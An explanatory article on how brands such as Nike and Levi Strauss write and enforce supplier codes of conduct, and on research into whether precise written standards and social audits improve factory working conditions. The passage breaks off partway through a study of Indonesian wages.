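# Supplier codes of conduct and the limits of precise written standards in global factories

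## What is a supplier code of conduct, and how is it enforced?

A supplier code of conduct is a buyer's written set of rules for how the factories that supply it must treat their workers. The buyer is a brand or retailer, such as Nike or Levi Strauss, and it usually doesn't own the factories. According to the US Department of Labor's *What Makes a Good Code of Conduct?*, codes have come to share a core of provisions on pay, hours, benefits, health and safety, and freedom of association (the right to form and join unions), along with enforcement provisions that can go as far as ending the business relationship.

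Buyers check compliance through social audits, which are inspections of a factory's labor practices against the code. Codes, audits and the consequences that buyers attach to them make up private regulation. The sociologist Bartley describes this as a model in which rules travel along supply chains and do not rely on governments. The model spread fast. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) cites a World Bank estimate of more than 1,000 corporate codes by 2003, and Toffel, Short and Ouellet report that every Fortune 500 company has adopted a supplier code.

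### Brands without factories

Nike is the best-documented case. Phil Knight and Bill Bowerman founded it in 1964 to import Japanese running shoes, because they believed competitors who still manufactured in the United States and Germany were paying too much for labor. As costs in Japan rose, Nike moved its orders to Korea and Taiwan, which made 86% of its athletic shoes by 1982, and later to Indonesia, China and Vietnam. Nike also ran two shoe factories in New England for a while but closed them in the 1980s. The minimum wage in Jakarta was around $1 a day when Nike arrived in 1988, compared with $8 in South Korea and $14 in Taiwan, according to State Department figures that ProPublica cites. By the mid-2000s, more than 600,000 people in over 800 factories made Nike's products, while Nike itself employed about 24,000.

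Several firms can stand between the brand and the sewing line. Locke's *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* retells how one pair of Nike cross-trainers was made. Designers in Oregon sent specifications to a firm in Taiwan, which developed plans and sent them to engineers in South Korea. The engineers' company had the shoes assembled at a Korean-owned factory outside Jakarta.

Nike's managers at first refused responsibility for the workers in such a factory because they were not Nike's employees. Levi Strauss had already taken a different view, and in 1991 it issued sourcing guidelines with one part for judging a country's risks and another for matters a supplier could control. Levi Strauss & Co.'s *2025 Supplier Code of Conduct Implementation Guidebook* (2025) gives the motives as improving workers' lives, sourcing responsibly and protecting the company's commercial interests. Nike wrote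 its first code in 1992. That year *Harper's Magazine* printed the pay slip of an Indonesian worker who earned $1.03 a day, and calculated that she would need more than 44,000 years to match Michael Jordan's annual income from Nike. Reports of child labor in Pakistan and Cambodia and of bad conditions in China and Vietnam followed over the decade.

On May 12, 1998, Knight told the National Press Club in Washington that "the Nike product has become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse." He was conceding the damage to Nike's name rather than confessing to the abuses. *The Nike Controversy* (Wilsey and Lichtig) reproduces longer excerpts, in which he introduces the line as something others had said and goes on to praise Nike's newer Asian factories as the most advanced in the world. The speech also committed Nike to a minimum age of 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere,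 US standards for indoor air, and a role for non-governmental organizations (NGOs) in monitoring. The age limits covered only new hires, as *Nike brings in rules to cut child labour* (Blamires, 1998) reported the next day.

Brands took on this work partly because many governments in producing countries could not enforce their own labor laws. Scholars have disagreed ever since about whether private rules were the right response. Locke and colleagues summarize the critics' case, which is that private monitoring crowds out government inspectors and unions and exists mainly to protect brands from liability and bad publicity. Defenders see private rules as a flexible response to weak states and argue that they can even strengthen public enforcement under some conditions.

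### One factory through the cycle

In the mid-2000s, a garment factory that wanted Nike's orders first had to sign the company's code and post it in its main workspaces in the workers' language, according to Locke and colleagues. By signing, the factory agreed, among other things, to pay at least the legal minimum wage or the prevailing industry wage, whichever was higher, to schedule no more than 60 hours a week on a regular basis, to keep records that would prove compliance, and to admit inspectors with or without notice. Levi Strauss & Co.'s *Protecting and Honoring Human Rights* explains that the company makes following its code a contractual duty, included in the supply agreement that every supplier signs.

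Next came approval. Nike vetted the factory before placing any order, and in 2004 it passed only 57% of the candidates.

Nike then inspected approved factories regularly. Once or twice a year, its production staff spent about a day on a general check of labor, safety and environmental conditions. Nike's own compliance specialists conducted a much more thorough inspection, the Management Audit or M-Audit, which took 48 hours of work over several days. They always gave advance notice, and they scored more than 80 items on hiring, treatment of workers, communication with management, and pay. The weighted scores added up to a total between 0 and 100.

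Audits everywhere use much the same techniques. Auditors read documents such as time records, payroll and proofs of age, walk through the plant to check exits, machines and chemicals, and interview managers and workers. Levi Strauss & Co. also uses information from outside sources and cautions that a single method may not establish whether a problem exists.

Nike's local compliance manager then summarized everything known about the factory in a letter grade for the people who placed orders. A factory with an A could have at most five minor issues outstanding. Workweeks between 60 and 72 hours, or verbal abuse, meant a C. A factory earned a D for underage workers, pay below the legal wage, falsified records or refusing entry to inspectors, among other offenses. The grade also depended on how promptly the factory fixed problems. If more than 40% of its open items were overdue, it got a D even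 if none of them was serious.

Those open items were listed in a corrective action plan, which sets out the violations, remedies and deadlines that a factory receives after an audit. Levi Strauss's current guidebook, for example, sorts violations into four ratings, each with its own time limit.

| Rating | Example | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | Forced labor, falsified records | Immediately |
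| Immediate action+ | Unpaid overtime premiums | One month |
| Immediate action | No confidential channel for complaints | Two months |
| Continuous improvement | Gaps in written company policies | Four to six months |

A supplier that misses the two-month deadline moves up to the one-month category, and one that misses the one-month deadline moves to zero tolerance. The guidebook also prescribes remedies for individual findings. For example, if an auditor finds a 14-year-old working in a country where the legal minimum is 14, the factory must still remove the child at once because the company's own minimum is 15. The child should have the option of a job there when they reach working age.

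A later audit is supposed to check whether the factory made the repairs. Repeat audits were uncommon in Nike's case. Of the 575 factories with at least one M-Audit in the data that Locke and colleagues analyzed, 117 had a second and five had a third. Nike's managers said they concentrated on high-risk factories and on suppliers they hoped to keep.

A supplier that violates the code can ultimately lose orders. An earlier version of the Levi Strauss code let the company either withdraw production from a violator or require a corrective action plan. The current guidebook leans toward correcting violations. Levi Strauss will not place orders with a new supplier that has a zero-tolerance violation, but with an existing supplier it tries to fix the problem and to leave only if the supplier is unwilling or unable to fix it promptly.

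### Who inspects, and who pays

Buyers' own employees do some of the auditing. Nike had 90 compliance staff in 21 countries in the mid-2000s, and it had brought its most thorough audit in-house after scandals over audits by outside firms.

Hired firms do much of the remaining auditing. Esbenshade (2012), in *Review of Private Regulation*, traces this commercial model to Los Angeles, where it grew out of a US Department of Labor program that sanctioned brands whose contractors broke the law. The industry now estimates its revenues at $300 million a year or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). The firms' visits may be announced, unannounced, or made within a range of dates that the factory knows.

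Multi-stakeholder bodies also audit factories. The Fair Labor Association (FLA), which brings together companies, universities and NGOs, sent independent monitors unannounced to 5% of Nike's suppliers each year and published the reports without naming the factories. Better Work, a partnership between the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's private-sector arm, assesses clothing factories in some countries and trains their workers and managers. Most factories serve several brands, each of which may audit them, so companies including Levi Strauss have begun moving to a shared industry assessment.

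Either the buyer or the supplier pays the audit firm. Human Rights Watch cites an academic analysis of one large manufacturer with 70 brand customers, which found that the brand made the factory pay in nearly half the cases, at $645 to $3,700 an audit. Both arrangements leave the auditor dependent on a client who may prefer a clean report, and auditors told Human Rights Watch that they felt more pressure when the client was the factory. Nike, which had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit its code from 1994, dealt with the same concern. In 1998 Nike's Phil Knight called it absurd, arguing that accountants depend on their independence for their living and that if paid auditors could not be trusted, the whole New York Stock Exchange was based on fraud.

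### From rule to remedy

In theory, the system works in steps. The buyer gives the factory a clear rule, and auditors check for violations. Their findings lead consumers to put pressure on the brand, and the brand to put pressure on the factory, which then fixes the violations. The buyer can write a clear rule alone, but every later step depends on other people. Three decades of research on factories can help explain what else must be true for an organization to meet a clear written standard.

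A clear written rule helps workers only if following it produces the conditions its writers wanted. In *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review of a book by the labor scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla, Riles (2021) lists the belief that compliance has this effect among those Kuruvilla tests.

Auditors can reliably detect violations only if the factory looks the same on the day of the audit as on other days, its records are genuine and its workers speak freely. Human Rights Watch describes factories that keep two sets of books and coach workers on what to tell auditors, and consultancies that sell help with both.

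Consumers can apply pressure only if they learn what auditors found, and most audit reports never become public. A buyer can threaten to withdraw orders, but the threat works only if the buyer is willing to give up a cheap and punctual supplier and the loss would hurt that supplier. In the sample that Locke and colleagues studied, Nike took on average 47% of a factory's capacity, so a typical supplier had other customers. Esbenshade argues that brands' own prices and schedules often force contractors to break the brands' codes, and Riles notes that compliance departments tend to have little say over where orders go.

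Finally, remedy assumes that the factory can comply. Levi Strauss will drop an existing supplier on two grounds, unwillingness or inability to comply, which call for different treatment. A threat may change an unwilling manager's mind, but it doesn't help a manager who cannot plan production well enough to finish an order without illegal overtime. *Virtue Out of Necessity?*, by Locke, Amengual and Mangla, contrasts the usual audit, backed by the threat of ending the relationship, with a cooperative kind in which auditor and factory look for the cause of a violation together.

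### When rule, practice and purpose come apart

Organization scholars use the term decoupling when a rule is not put into practice or does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, but the rule does not achieve its purpose. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, describes the difference as one between the letter of a rule and its spirit. Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, apply the idea to factory labor standards.

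Conditions at a shoe factory near Ho Chi Minh City were a notorious example of practice departing from written policy. Nike's 1992 code required suppliers to obey local law on wages, health and safety. In January 1997 Ernst & Young completed a confidential audit of the plant, which a Korean subcontractor owned, and the report reached the press that November. According to the journalist Danielle Knight's summary in *Nike's Initiative to Improve Factory Conditions* (1998), workers in parts of the plant breathed carcinogens at 177 times the local legal limit and worked 65 hours a week, well beyond what Vietnamese law allowed, for about ten dollars. The rule was clear enough, and the auditors had found the violations. Locke and colleagues cite the same audit to illustrate how incentives bias paid inspectors, so the report may have understated how bad conditions were.

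The factories around Jakarta that make Nike shoes are an example of means-ends decoupling. For a 2026 investigation, a reporter for The Oregonian/OregonLive, working with ProPublica, interviewed about 100 workers from more than ten Indonesian suppliers. They said the factories were clean and paid on time, that forced overtime was no longer a problem, and that employers tended to follow government regulations. All reported earning around the minimum wage, and 63 pay slips from three factories showed averages between 1.1 and 1.4 times the minimum. So the factories appear to follow the rule on legal pay. But workers described the typical wage as enough for one person, and one estimated that as many as 70% of her colleagues had second jobs. One woman who cuts fabric for 1,600 pairs of sneakers a day runs a shop in front of her home before and after her shift.

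Nike disputes that the purpose has gone unmet. It says that 66% of the workers for whom it has data earn a living wage, meaning enough for basic needs and a little more. The minimum wage in Jakarta is also above one independent foundation's estimate of a living wage. Whether these factories are a case of means-ends decoupling, in which rules are followed but don't achieve their purpose, depends on whether the foundation's estimate or the workers' own household accounts better measure a sufficient wage.

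## How precise are the codes, and does their wording predict what companies do?

A written rule is precise when it states exactly what must be done, by whom, by when and how someone will check it. The Levi Strauss code is much less precise than that, with only a few sentences of principle on each subject. Levi Strauss & Co. gives the details in a separate guidebook, over nearly 300 pages.

### From principle to checklist

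On working hours, the company's principle is to favor partners with workweeks under 60 hours and not to use contractors who regularly require more. An auditor cannot measure "favors" or "regularly," so the guidebook limits regular hours to 48 a week and overtime to 12 hours a week and 48 hours a month. A factory that exceeds 60 overtime hours a month commits a more serious violation. Overtime of more than four hours a day becomes a zero-tolerance violation if it continues regularly for more than three months in a year. Workers must also punch in and out themselves, which makes it harder for supervisors to fake the time records that auditors read.

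These limits are slightly stricter than the principle. Forty-eight regular hours and 12 hours of overtime make a 60-hour week. An average month has about 4.3 weeks, so if a factory ran 60-hour weeks all month, each worker would do about 52 hours of overtime, which is over the monthly overtime limit of 48.

The rules on fire exits are meant to let workers leave quickly and safely in an emergency. A floor with up to 150 workers needs at least two exits, a floor with more than 150 needs three, and a building with 1,000 or more workers needs four. Every workstation must be within 61 meters of an exit. Doors must be at least 81 centimeters wide, open outward and stay unlocked during working hours. An appendix lists further items for an inspector to mark yes or no. For example, the door latch should be between 86 and 122 centimeters above the floor, and opening the door should take no more than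 67 newtons of force, about what it takes to lift seven kilograms. Some judgment is still needed, because factories must add exits wherever the layout and the number of workers would endanger people if fire or smoke blocked a single exit, and the rules give no numerical threshold for this.

Precision can vary widely within one document, as the guidebook's rules on toilets show. A dormitory must have at least one toilet for every 15 occupants who lack a private one, as well as toilet paper, soap and a connection to a sewer or septic tank. On the factory floor, where the same people may spend 60 hours a week, the guidebook requires only "enough" toilets for the workforce and refers managers to local regulations for the number. It is stricter about access. Workers must be able to use the toilet without asking permission, and a factory violates the standard if a supervisor times their visits.

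Levi Strauss also tries to put numbers on things that are harder to observe. To check that a factory has explained its pay system, an auditor interviews workers, 80% of whom should know their benefits and understand how the factory calculates them. On the right to organize, the guidebook lists acts that employers must avoid, such as sending managers to organizing meetings or granting unscheduled raises during a union campaign. It also requires a climate free of pressure and fear, which an inspector can only learn about from workers who are willing to discuss it.

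### Where exact rules still leave room

The guidebook's detailed rules are not always consistent. In one sample case, a factory has run 72-hour weeks for four months. Assuming 48 regular hours a week, that is about 104 hours of overtime a month, well over the 60-hour threshold for the more serious violation, which a factory must correct within one month. Yet the guidebook gives this case the milder rating and allows eight weeks. The text also puts blocked exits in the more serious category, but a photo caption gives the milder rating to a fire exit behind a trash container. Two auditors could therefore both follow the guidebook and give the same factory different deadlines.

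Other discrepancies look like slips. The main text requires factories to keep outdoor storage at least 7.5 meters (25 feet) from building walls, but the checklist gives the distance as 25 meters (7.5 feet). An auditor who relies on the checklist would demand either more than three times the intended distance or less than a third of it, depending on which unit they read. A buyer that writes down more numbers has more to keep consistent. Levi Strauss advises users who are still unsure after consulting the guidebook and their own judgment to contact a regional manager.

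A precise deadline also does not make a repair feasible. If a dormitory floor has only one exit, the recommended time for building a second is four weeks, whether or not the factory has the money and an available builder.

Buyers must also decide how to combine many exact findings into one judgment. The Nike audit that Locke and colleagues studied used a weighted total of more than 80 items. In such a total, good marks on many minor items can offset a bad mark on a serious one. Nike's letter grades prevented this for the worst offenses, because any one of them was enough for a D.

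Factories that serve several brands face a further problem, because the brands' numbers may differ. If one rule is stricter, a factory can follow that one. For example, a factory that sewed for both Nike, whose minimum age for clothing workers is 16, and Levi Strauss, whose minimum is 15, could hire no one under 16. But when two buyers specify different positions for the same piece of equipment, neither rule is stricter, and the factory might not be able to satisfy both. It could do so if both rules said only that the equipment must be easy to reach.

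### Exact for the factory, loose for the buyer

The guidebook is most exact about what the supplier must do. The factory with 72-hour weeks must write a plan to reduce its hours. Neither the limits on hours nor the remedies mention the buyer's delivery dates or late changes to orders, although these affect how much overtime a factory needs. A factory that lacks the required building documents must commission and pay for a structural survey by a contractor that Levi Strauss approves. A factory without a water meter should install one, and the company says it cannot offer technical help with the installation.

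Levi Strauss describes its own conduct in places, but it promises only to "endeavor" to favor repairs over leaving a supplier. The guidebook sets a deadline and a method of verification for the factory's repairs but not for this promise.

Most large companies' codes commit the buyer to even less. In *Do companies walk the talk?*, Vandenbroucke, Pluut, Erkens and colleagues (2024) started from 1,241 of the world's largest listed companies, based in 30 countries, and analyzed 810 codes that applied only to suppliers, which they had collected in 2020 and 2021. They extracted each code's implementation provisions, the passages on how the buyer or supplier would assess, support or enforce compliance.

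The researchers first searched these passages for keywords belonging to five kinds of management system. Risk assessment and monitoring, which includes audits, appeared in 47.8% of codes, corrective action in 47.3%, and training in 23.3%. Channels through which workers can report problems appeared in 32.4%, according to Vandenbroucke (2025) in *Navigating corporate responsibility in global supply chains using codes of conduct*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work. The fifth system was transparency about the supply chain. Only 46 codes, or 5.7%, mentioned all five. More than a third of codes had no implementation provisions or had provisions that mentioned none of the five.

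Even these figures make the codes look somewhat better than they are, because the keywords for corrective action included "termination." A code that only threatened to end the contract was therefore counted as having a corrective process.

The researchers then rated each code from 1 to 5 on how it distributed responsibility, and gave companies without a code a zero.

| Rating | What the implementation provisions contain |
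|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, or nothing noteworthy |
| 2 | Recommendations to the supplier |
| 3 | Obligations for the supplier |
| 4 | Obligations for the supplier and the buyer |
| 5 | Obligations for both, and a procedure for violations |

Sixty percent of codes received a rating of 3, and 83% received a 3 or lower. A rating in that range means the code did not commit the company that wrote it to any implementation. About 5% received the top rating. Codes commonly said that the company "reserves the right" to do something, such as inspect a factory, which allows it to act but does not require it to.

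The study took one document from each company, so it would have missed promises in a separate guidebook or a purchasing contract. As Vandenbroucke and colleagues acknowledge, codes are only part of what companies say about labor standards. The 83% figure therefore describes only the codes, and some of those companies may have accepted duties elsewhere.

The law may give companies a reason to stay vague about their own duties. Vandenbroucke concludes that codes do not yet have recognized legal value in court, but that a company that breaks its published commitments might be liable for misleading consumers. Liability would depend on what the code says. A buyer that wrote down exact duties for itself, such as a minimum notice period for changing an order, would make any failure easier to prove, a risk it does not take when it sets duties for its suppliers.

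### Do the words match the practice?

Companies that write better codes might also take labor standards more seriously, so a code could be informative even if it requires little of the buyer. To test this, Vandenbroucke and colleagues compared their data with scores from KnowTheChain, a nonprofit that rates companies from 0 to 100 on their efforts against forced labor in supply chains. Of the 129 technology, food and clothing companies that KnowTheChain rated in 2020–2021, 94 were also in the researchers' database, 77 with a supplier code and 17 without.

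Companies with a code scored 34 out of 100 on average and companies without one scored 32, both of which are low. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.349), which means a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if the two groups did not differ.

The ratings of the codes were no better predictors. Companies whose codes put more responsibility on the buyer tended to have higher KnowTheChain scores, but none of the correlations was significant. The same was true of companies whose codes mentioned more management systems.

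References to some individual topics did correlate with companies' scores. Companies whose codes referred more often to grievance channels had significantly higher scores. So did those whose codes referred more often to training, especially in their scores for tracing their supply chains. Frequent references to audits and to corrective action, including termination, were associated with lower scores, but these correlations were not significant. Based on these results, Vandenbroucke and colleagues recommend that companies favor hotlines and training over audits and threats.

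That recommendation goes further than the comparison can support. The study's appendix correlates the frequency of five groups of keywords with 13 KnowTheChain scores, producing 65 correlations. Even if none of the keywords were related to the scores, about three of the 65 would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The analysis also looks at only two variables at a time. A large consumer brand under pressure from campaigners may write about hotlines and also run a better program without one causing the other.

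The comparison is also somewhat circular. KnowTheChain bases its scores partly on what companies publish, along with information they supply on request, outside allegations and third-party checks. A grievance channel described in a supplier code could therefore raise both a company's score and its keyword count. This overlap makes the positive links less convincing. It should also have made codes in general better predictors of the scores, so it cannot explain why they mostly failed to predict them.

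The small sample may explain that. With fewer than 100 companies, a correlation below about 0.2 could not reach significance, and the group without a code had only 17 members. The study could easily have missed a weak relationship between codes and company practice, though it would probably have detected a strong one.

Even a larger sample would not show the effect on workers, because KnowTheChain rates companies' policies and management, not hours, pay or safety in their suppliers' factories. A company can earn credit for a hotline that hardly anyone calls. In interviews for Vandenbroucke's thesis, some human rights specialists at multinationals said that few workers used theirs. The specialists also said that people inside their own companies knew little about the code, and that it was hard to get procurement teams, who deal with suppliers directly, to adopt it. If the people placing orders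 barely know the code, its wording will have little influence on what they ask of a factory.

### Is a better code a more precise one?

The ratings in this study measure whom a code binds, how firmly, and whether it provides for violations, which only partly captures precision. A code with exact limits on hours, exits and pay would get a 3 if only the supplier had duties under it, while a vaguer code could get a 4 if the buyer also accepted some responsibility. The weak results therefore provide little evidence about whether exact rules work better than loose ones.

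An earlier study by Vandenbroucke and two co-authors, a chapter of the thesis, comes closer to measuring precision. It examined 880 codes, including some that covered employees as well as suppliers, by hand and with software that compares texts. The codes listed similar rights. Vandenbroucke reports that up to 90% contained the same standard set, including bans on child labor and forced labor, and about 70% mentioned freedom of association or collective bargaining. Only 30% referred to a specific law or international convention. The codes differed much more in length and in how far they developed each topic. Companies in industries where reputation matters most wrote more specific labor provisions.

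That study measured the text of the codes and did not examine conditions in factories. But its finding about reputation shows why a simple comparison of detailed and vague codes would be hard to interpret. If companies under public scrutiny write more detailed codes, they may also spend more on inspections and choose better factories. Their suppliers could then have better conditions even if the detail contributed nothing. A fair test would have to vary the wording while keeping the buyer, inspections and penalties the same.

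In *Why Do Supplier Codes of Conduct Fail to Improve Supply Chains?*, van Hoek (2026) summarizes a study he conducted with Sebastian Brockhaus and Florentina Bardan, which examined codes from 1999 to 2024 and included 20 interviews with supply chain leaders. Over that period, codes became nearly universal and covered more subjects, but they remained largely legalistic lists of banned practices. Most companies enforced them mainly on their direct suppliers. The researchers attribute the disappointing results less to the rules than to how buyers work with suppliers, and they favor shared goals and continuous improvement. Van Hoek reports no separate test of whether more precise codes worked better.

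Vandenbroucke's thesis also includes a systematic review of research on whether codes improve working conditions. A database search returned 1,953 articles, of which 33 were empirical studies that met her criteria. Ten of these studies found little or no improvement. Five found codes effective overall, with qualifications, and eight found convincing gains in health and safety. Two found that codes had made some conditions worse.

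Vandenbroucke drew on these studies to list factors that help explain where conditions are better or codes work better. Some belong to the country, such as its labor laws and press freedom. Others belong to the buyer, such as the prices it pays and its spending on compliance, or to the factory, such as its size and whether it has an independent union. The list also includes long, trusting relationships between buyer and supplier, but not the precision of the code. This omission is weak evidence that wording matters less than the listed factors, because researchers may not have examined precision. Neither the review nor the text studies isolate the effect of precision, so they do not show whether a more exact rule, with everything else equal, makes a factory safer or its workweek shorter.

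Limits on working hours are as easy to express in numbers as the width of a fire exit, so Vandenbroucke's review allows a rough comparison between hours and health and safety. Its text groups hours with the standards that tend to improve under codes, but its table of findings for individual rights lists several studies that found gains in health and safety and none that found a specific gain in working hours. A factory can often widen a door or unlock an exit on its own, but shorter hours may also depend on when the buyer wants its order.

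## Did working conditions improve in audited factories?

Nike's own records provide some of the most detailed evidence on this question. Locke and colleagues obtained its audit data on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. The data include scores from Nike's most thorough audit and the letter grades that its local compliance managers gave each factory. The scores improved, but grades fell at more factories than they rose.

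### Higher scores, lower grades

On their first thorough audit, 575 factories scored an average of 65 out of 100, with individual scores ranging from about 20 to 90. Scores differed little between clothing, shoe and equipment factories, but varied more by location. Factories in the Americas averaged 77, and those in Nike's South Asian region, which included Indonesia, averaged 58.

The 117 factories that had a second audit averaged 64 on the first and 70 on the second. Their first scores were close to the overall average, so the gain is probably not just a rebound from an unusually bad first audit. The five factories that had a third audit averaged 82 on it. Average first-audit scores also rose slightly, from 64 in 2002 to 67 in 2004.

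The grades cover many more factories. For 763 of them, Locke and colleagues compared the first grade on record with the latest.

| Change in grade | Factories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up two or three | 49 | 6% |
| Up one | 116 | 15% |
| None | 323 | 42% |
| Down one | 181 | 24% |
| Down two or three | 94 | 12% |

Grades improved at 22% of factories and declined at 36%, and the average factory lost about a fifth of a grade. Locke and colleagues point out that conditions stayed the same or worsened at almost 80% of the factories. This figure makes the results look worse than they were, because it includes factories that kept an A or a B. More than two-thirds of all the grades Nike gave in these years were As or Bs.

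Locke and colleagues suggest two reasons why the measures gave different results. First, the thorough audit relies heavily on documents, while the grade also reflects a local manager's opinion of how seriously the factory takes labor standards. Second, as Nike's compliance managers suggested in interviews, factories may have learned to do well on the audit by preparing their paperwork and coaching their workers, without fooling the local staff who graded them.

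The way Nike calculated the two measures may also have contributed. A factory that fixed a dozen small faults but started working a tenth of its staff 75 hours a week could gain points on the audit and still drop to a D.

Nike may also have graded more strictly. It introduced the thorough audit in the summer of 2002, and a longer inspection tends to find more problems. An A allowed only a few minor issues, so closer inspection could lower a factory's grade even if nothing in the factory had changed. Consistent with this, the average grade fell from 2.95 in 2002 to 2.55 in 2003, counting an A as 4 and a D as 1. Locke and colleagues also question these yearly averages because Nike may have begun to pay more attention to its worst suppliers.

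They conclude that monitoring alone produced limited and perhaps mixed results. The data support this well, because a large, general improvement should have shown up in the grades as well as the scores. The evidence that conditions deteriorated at a third of the factories is weaker, since stricter grading could explain some of the decline.

### What went with better conditions

Locke and colleagues also asked why factories that made similar goods for the same company treated their workers so differently. Their full regression analysis used the first audit scores of 311 factories to estimate how the score varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant.

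Factories that Nike staff visited more often had better scores. Each additional visit was associated with a score about half a point higher, or about 0.7 points higher after controlling for region. Factories received between five and six visits on average, so scores could differ by several points between factories with few visits and those with many.

The association remained when the researchers left out visits by compliance staff and counted only those by production, quality and purchasing staff, so more frequent inspection did not seem to explain it. Their fieldwork suggested another reason. At some factories, Nike's production specialists were helping to introduce quality programs and lean manufacturing, a way of organizing work to reduce waste and delays. These factories could plan their orders better, so they needed less overtime, and they shared some of the savings with workers through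 higher wages. Their managers had also invested in training and did not want to lose skilled workers to competitors. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017), a later study of more than 300 Nike clothing suppliers, linked lean manufacturing to a 15-percentage-point drop in noncompliance, mainly on wages and hours.

The association between visits and scores does not show that the visits improved conditions. The analysis uses each factory's first score, so it compares different factories and does not track any factory before and after the visits. Nike may have sent its specialists to factories that were already well run, because those were the most likely to succeed with a new production system. Good managers could also have both attracted the visits and treated workers better. The statistical support is also weaker without the regional controls, when the result was significant only at the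 10 percent level, a lenient threshold that chance alone would pass one time in ten.

In Nike's data, factories that sold more of their output to Nike scored lower. A factory that worked only for Nike scored an estimated four to nine points lower than one that did hardly any work for it. This is surprising because a supplier that depends on one buyer has more to lose if that buyer leaves, so it should be more eager to comply. Locke and colleagues suggest that when several brands buy from one factory, their demands may reinforce each other. Compliance managers at Nike and other brands told the researchers that they informally share information about common suppliers.

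Kuruvilla and colleagues also found little sign of buyer influence at the Chinese suppliers of a clothing brand and a home products brand. They looked at violations of rules on wages, hours, overtime pay and social security contributions. Suppliers with better audit scores did not comply better with these rules, and neither did suppliers that sold more of their output to the brand or had worked with it longer. The suppliers' own characteristics mattered more. Foreign-owned factories and more remote ones complied better, although ownership made no clear difference among Nike's suppliers.

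Kuruvilla and colleagues use the concept of field opacity to explain why private regulation has produced so little lasting improvement. A field is the set of organizations involved in an activity, here the buyers, factories, auditors and campaigners. It is opaque when its members cannot easily see what the others do or which practices lead to which results. A brand in an opaque field can complete every planned audit without knowing whether the audits shortened anyone's workweek, so it has little basis for dropping the ineffective parts of its program.

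For *Production Goes Global, Compliance Stays Local*, Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues (2015) analyzed Hewlett-Packard's audits of its electronics suppliers and visited production sites in seven countries. A factory's country predicted its compliance, while repeated audits, efforts to build suppliers' capabilities, and the buyer's power in the supply chain were not the key predictors.

However, if a program improved conditions by the same amount at every factory, a comparison between one buyer's favored and neglected suppliers would show no benefit. To find out whether conditions changed, researchers have to return to the same factories or compare them with factories outside the program.

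### Factories where conditions improved

Kuruvilla's book uses data from AUDCO, a global auditing company, and from the Better Work program. It also describes a more encouraging case, the supply chain of a global home products retailer. According to a chapter summary on ScienceGate, the retailer's factories made remarkable progress in compliance within a short time. Rapid improvement does happen in some supply chains, though it is not the usual result.

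Compliance data depend on what factories let auditors see. Egels-Zandén (2014), in *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct*, avoided this problem by having local interviewers talk to workers outside the factory gates, without telling management. In 2004 they covered nine toy factories in Guangdong, in southern China, that supplied three Swedish retailers, and in 2009 interviewers returned to four of them. Each time, interviewers asked more than 100 workers factual questions, such as how many days off they had in a month.

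The method was risky for those who used it. After one factory reported the organization that conducted the 2009 interviews, the Chinese authorities searched the organization's office and threatened to close it.

Egels-Zandén checked the factories against eight rules that appeared in both the retailers' codes and Chinese law.

| Rule | Factories complying in 2004 | Factories complying in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
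| Limits on working hours | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| At most six working days a week | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Legal minimum wage | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Extra pay for overtime | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Health and safety training | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| No workers under 16 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Copy of the employment contract | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Accident and pension insurance | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The improvement in pay was larger than the table suggests, because the legal minimum wage rose from about 40 to 100 euros a month over the same period. In 2004, some factories had paid as little as 20 euros a month in the low season. Working hours also fell, although no factory fully complied. Workweeks of 80 to 100 hours had been common in 2004. In the 2009 peak season, when the factories were producing for Christmas, the longest weeks were about 63 to 66 hours at three factories and 76 at the fourth.

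The codes may explain part of the improvement. One retailer, Top Toy, had doubled its auditing staff. The toy industry had also started a joint audit program, ICTI CARE, in 2004, and all four factories had passed its audits by 2009. Many large retailers took part, so a factory that failed could not easily turn to a less demanding customer. Auditors had also begun to punish deception more severely than violations, which gave factories a reason to admit problems. The factory managers agreed that stricter demands had improved conditions, but complained that buyers had pushed prices down over the same years and left them to pay for the changes.

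The managers gave a different account of working hours, saying that buyers often changed delivery dates and order sizes and then fined them for late deliveries. ICTI CARE set no rules for buyers, so this conflict remained.

Other changes in Guangdong could have produced many of the same improvements. A new labor law made the rules on employment contracts stricter. Factories were also short of workers in 2009, but not in 2004. At one factory with 700 employees, workers said that about ten people left every day, enough to equal the entire workforce in ten weeks. A manager losing workers that quickly has good reason to offer a day off and pay overtime properly, whatever the code requires. Egels-Zandén acknowledges these other possible causes and concludes that the codes were at least partly responsible. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot support a stronger conclusion.

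He also cautions against generalizing from the four factories. The retailers had picked the original nine as their best suppliers. All eight rules concern outcomes such as pay, hours and safety training, and none concerns the right to organize. Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter note in *Labour Standards in Global Production Networks* that research gives some reason to expect improvement in such outcomes, but not necessarily in freedom of association and collective bargaining.

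### Wages under activist pressure

Unlike the toy study, *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005) has a comparison group, but it measures the effect of activist pressure and does not isolate the effect of codes or audits. The economists Harrison and Scorse used factory-level data on Indonesian manufacturing from 1990 to 1996, when campaigners were publicizing conditions at suppliers of Nike, Reebok and Adidas.

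The difference-in-differences method compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Textile, clothing and shoe factories that exported paid production workers an average of $623 a year in 1990 and $886 in 1996, an increase of $263 in 1996 dollars. Exporters in other industries started at $824 and raised pay by $81. Pay therefore rose $182 more in the industries that activists targeted. Treating that $182 as the effect of the campaigns assumes that without them, pay in both groups would have risen by the same amount.

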